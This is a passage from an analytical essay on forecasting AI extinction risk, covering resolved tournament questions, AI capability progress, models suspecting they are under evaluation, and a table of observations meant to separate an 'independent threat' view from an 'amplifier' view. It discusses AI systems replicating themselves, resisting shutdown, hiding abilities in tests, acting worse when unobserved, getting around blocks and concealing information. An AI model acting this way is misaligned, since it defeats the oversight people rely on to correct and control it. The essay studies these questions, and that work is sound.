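That is good evidence that interviews produce better questions, though the comparison is a little unfair because users of forecasting websites don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The panel was also very small, with only eight people, all relatively sceptical. The study measured how much they thought they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Rosenberg and colleagues saw such a mismatch among concerned participants, who said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, although some lowered those forecasts during the study because governments had started to pay attention.

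The method also takes a lot of work, including long interviews, careful drafting and hundreds of conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would affect the chance of another. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of this work. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasts, which the whole method depends on, as a challenge AI has yet to meet.

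### Where the 2030 questions stand

By late 2026, nearly half the time from the 2023 study to its 2030 deadline had passed. Its strongest question is strictly worded. An evaluator must conclude that the best models can make workable plans for copying themselves without human help, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The evidence has to come from the real world or from tests that closely resemble it. If evaluators disagree, a panel decides what most of them believe.

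The best-known evidence from 2026 is not enough to answer yes. In February, the International AI Safety Report found only early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require. The break-ins that summer showed that AI can gain access to computers without permission, which is relevant to obtaining resources, but they did not show that a model can resist shutdown. Four years remain, so the concerned group should be only a little reassured that the answer is not yet yes.

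James, one of the sceptics, warned that even finding the three abilities in models might mean little. The models might have them "only barely" or never use them to hurt anyone, and the finding would probably prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

A related question is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour, which includes hacking on its own initiative. A lenient judge might already count OpenAI's temporary shutdown of its agent-training service in July 2026, but a strict one would say that the company interrupted training and kept the models. The choice of judge matters because the median sceptic had given the event a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%.

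The study's question about famous mathematical problems is easier to settle. The Navier–Stokes proof makes the answer yes, which the sceptics had thought more likely than the concerned group did.

Another question asks whether an AI system in 2030 will forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters on 100 set questions. AI is already close. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier and far too small a gap to rule out chance. Neither result shows AI beating people, so the question has not resolved, but a yes by 2030 now looks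 likely. A yes would change little, since the median forecast in the concerned group would be 26% after a yes and 21% after a no, and the median among sceptics would be 0.2% and 0.1%.

### Whether a good record on AI earns trust on extinction

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether, if one side turns out to be right about AI in 2030, we should trust its forecast for 2100, but left the question open. Some of the forecasts from its 2022 tournament have since resolved.

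The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to that result and the actual results on three standard tests of language models, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

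Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when he scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. Developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

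Sceptics have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Those whose low forecasts of extinction risk depend on slow progress should therefore be less confident that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone. The errors all run in the same direction, so bad luck is a poor explanation for them.

But the tournament gives little support to the idea that accurate forecasters see more danger. The experts' advantage disappeared when all 38 questions were counted, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their forecasts of existential risk. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, so neither group has shown much skill that we could expect to apply to forecasts for 2100.

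The experts may also have done better on AI because they generally expected rapid progress in their own fields. That expectation made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' error was larger.

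Forecasts of AI's mathematical ability test only the first premise of the argument for an independent threat. They don't directly test what goals AI systems will have or whether people will be able to correct them. The 2023 sceptics already expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, so faster progress only means this would happen sooner. The forecasting record is therefore a good reason to prefer the concerned side's dates, but only weak support for its view of what capable AI will do.

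More relevant forecasts will resolve by 2030. In one, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. This forecast is also mainly about capability.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators can answer questions about goals and control only if models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model could hide an ability or behave better than usual in a test.

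This matters for the study's strongest question because most of the expected agreement came from the possibility that the answer would be no. In another invented example, a concerned person thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can evade shutdown. If a test would detect the ability 90% of the time and never reports it by mistake, a clean result lowers her estimate to 4%. If the model can hide the ability so well that the test detects it only half the time, the same result lowers her estimate only to 18%, though a sceptic who trusts the test may consider the question settled.

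A positive result is less affected by this problem, since a model that evades shutdown in a realistic test plainly has the ability to do so. But the result may be weaker evidence of the model's inclinations. A model that takes a scenario for a game might do things it would refuse to do if it thought real people would suffer. The same doubt applies to the break-ins of 2026, because the models were completing exercises and may have mistaken the outside systems for part of the exercises.

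A model's suspicion that it is being tested also does not prove that it changes its behaviour, since it might mention the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. A model that was just as suspicious in ordinary use would have no special reason to behave better in the laboratory. Evaluators therefore need to compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it believes it is not. Records of ordinary use would help, as would experiments that change only the cues that a model uses to recognise a test.

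### Observations that separate the two positions

A question can divide the concerned from the sceptical without showing whether AI is an independent threat or an amplifier. For example, the study's questions about disasters caused by AI cover both an AI system that kills people on its own and a terrorist who uses AI to build a much deadlier biological weapon. A yes answer would therefore alarm everybody without settling the dispute about the nature of the threat.

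A better question is who chose the harmful action and what the AI system did when somebody tried to stop it. The third observation in the table is especially useful because a system that looks for another route after people block it meets the minimal definition of intending a harm. Researchers can also make this observation without waiting for a disaster.

The table lists what each side should expect by the end of 2030 if its view applies by then. Someone who expects AI to become an independent threat only in the 2040s could accept every prediction in the last column. The laboratory trial tests only the amplifier view, because AI could be an independent threat whether or not it helps people make weapons.

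| Observation | Expected if AI is an independent threat | Expected if AI is mainly an amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators test whether a leading model can copy itself, obtain resources and evade shutdown in realistic conditions | It can do all three without a person's help | It fails at one or more, or needs a person's help |
| Researchers compare how often a model breaks its rules when it believes people are watching and when it believes they are not | It breaks them more often when it feels unobserved, and the difference grows as models become more capable | The difference is small, or shrinks as engineers work on it |
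| Developers block an AI agent that has gone beyond its task | Some agents look for a way around the block | Agents stop, and most attempts to get around the block come from human users |
| Investigators trace AI interference that changed the result of a national election | In at least one case, no person ordered it | A party, government or other group ordered it in every case |
| An organisation tries to take back decisions that it had handed to AI | Some systems conceal information or obstruct the change | The change may be slow and costly, but the obstacles are money, habit and lost skills |
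| Researchers run a trial of whether AI helps trained people complete dangerous kinds of laboratory work, using harmless substitutes | Either result | AI raises the success rate substantially, and newer models raise it further |
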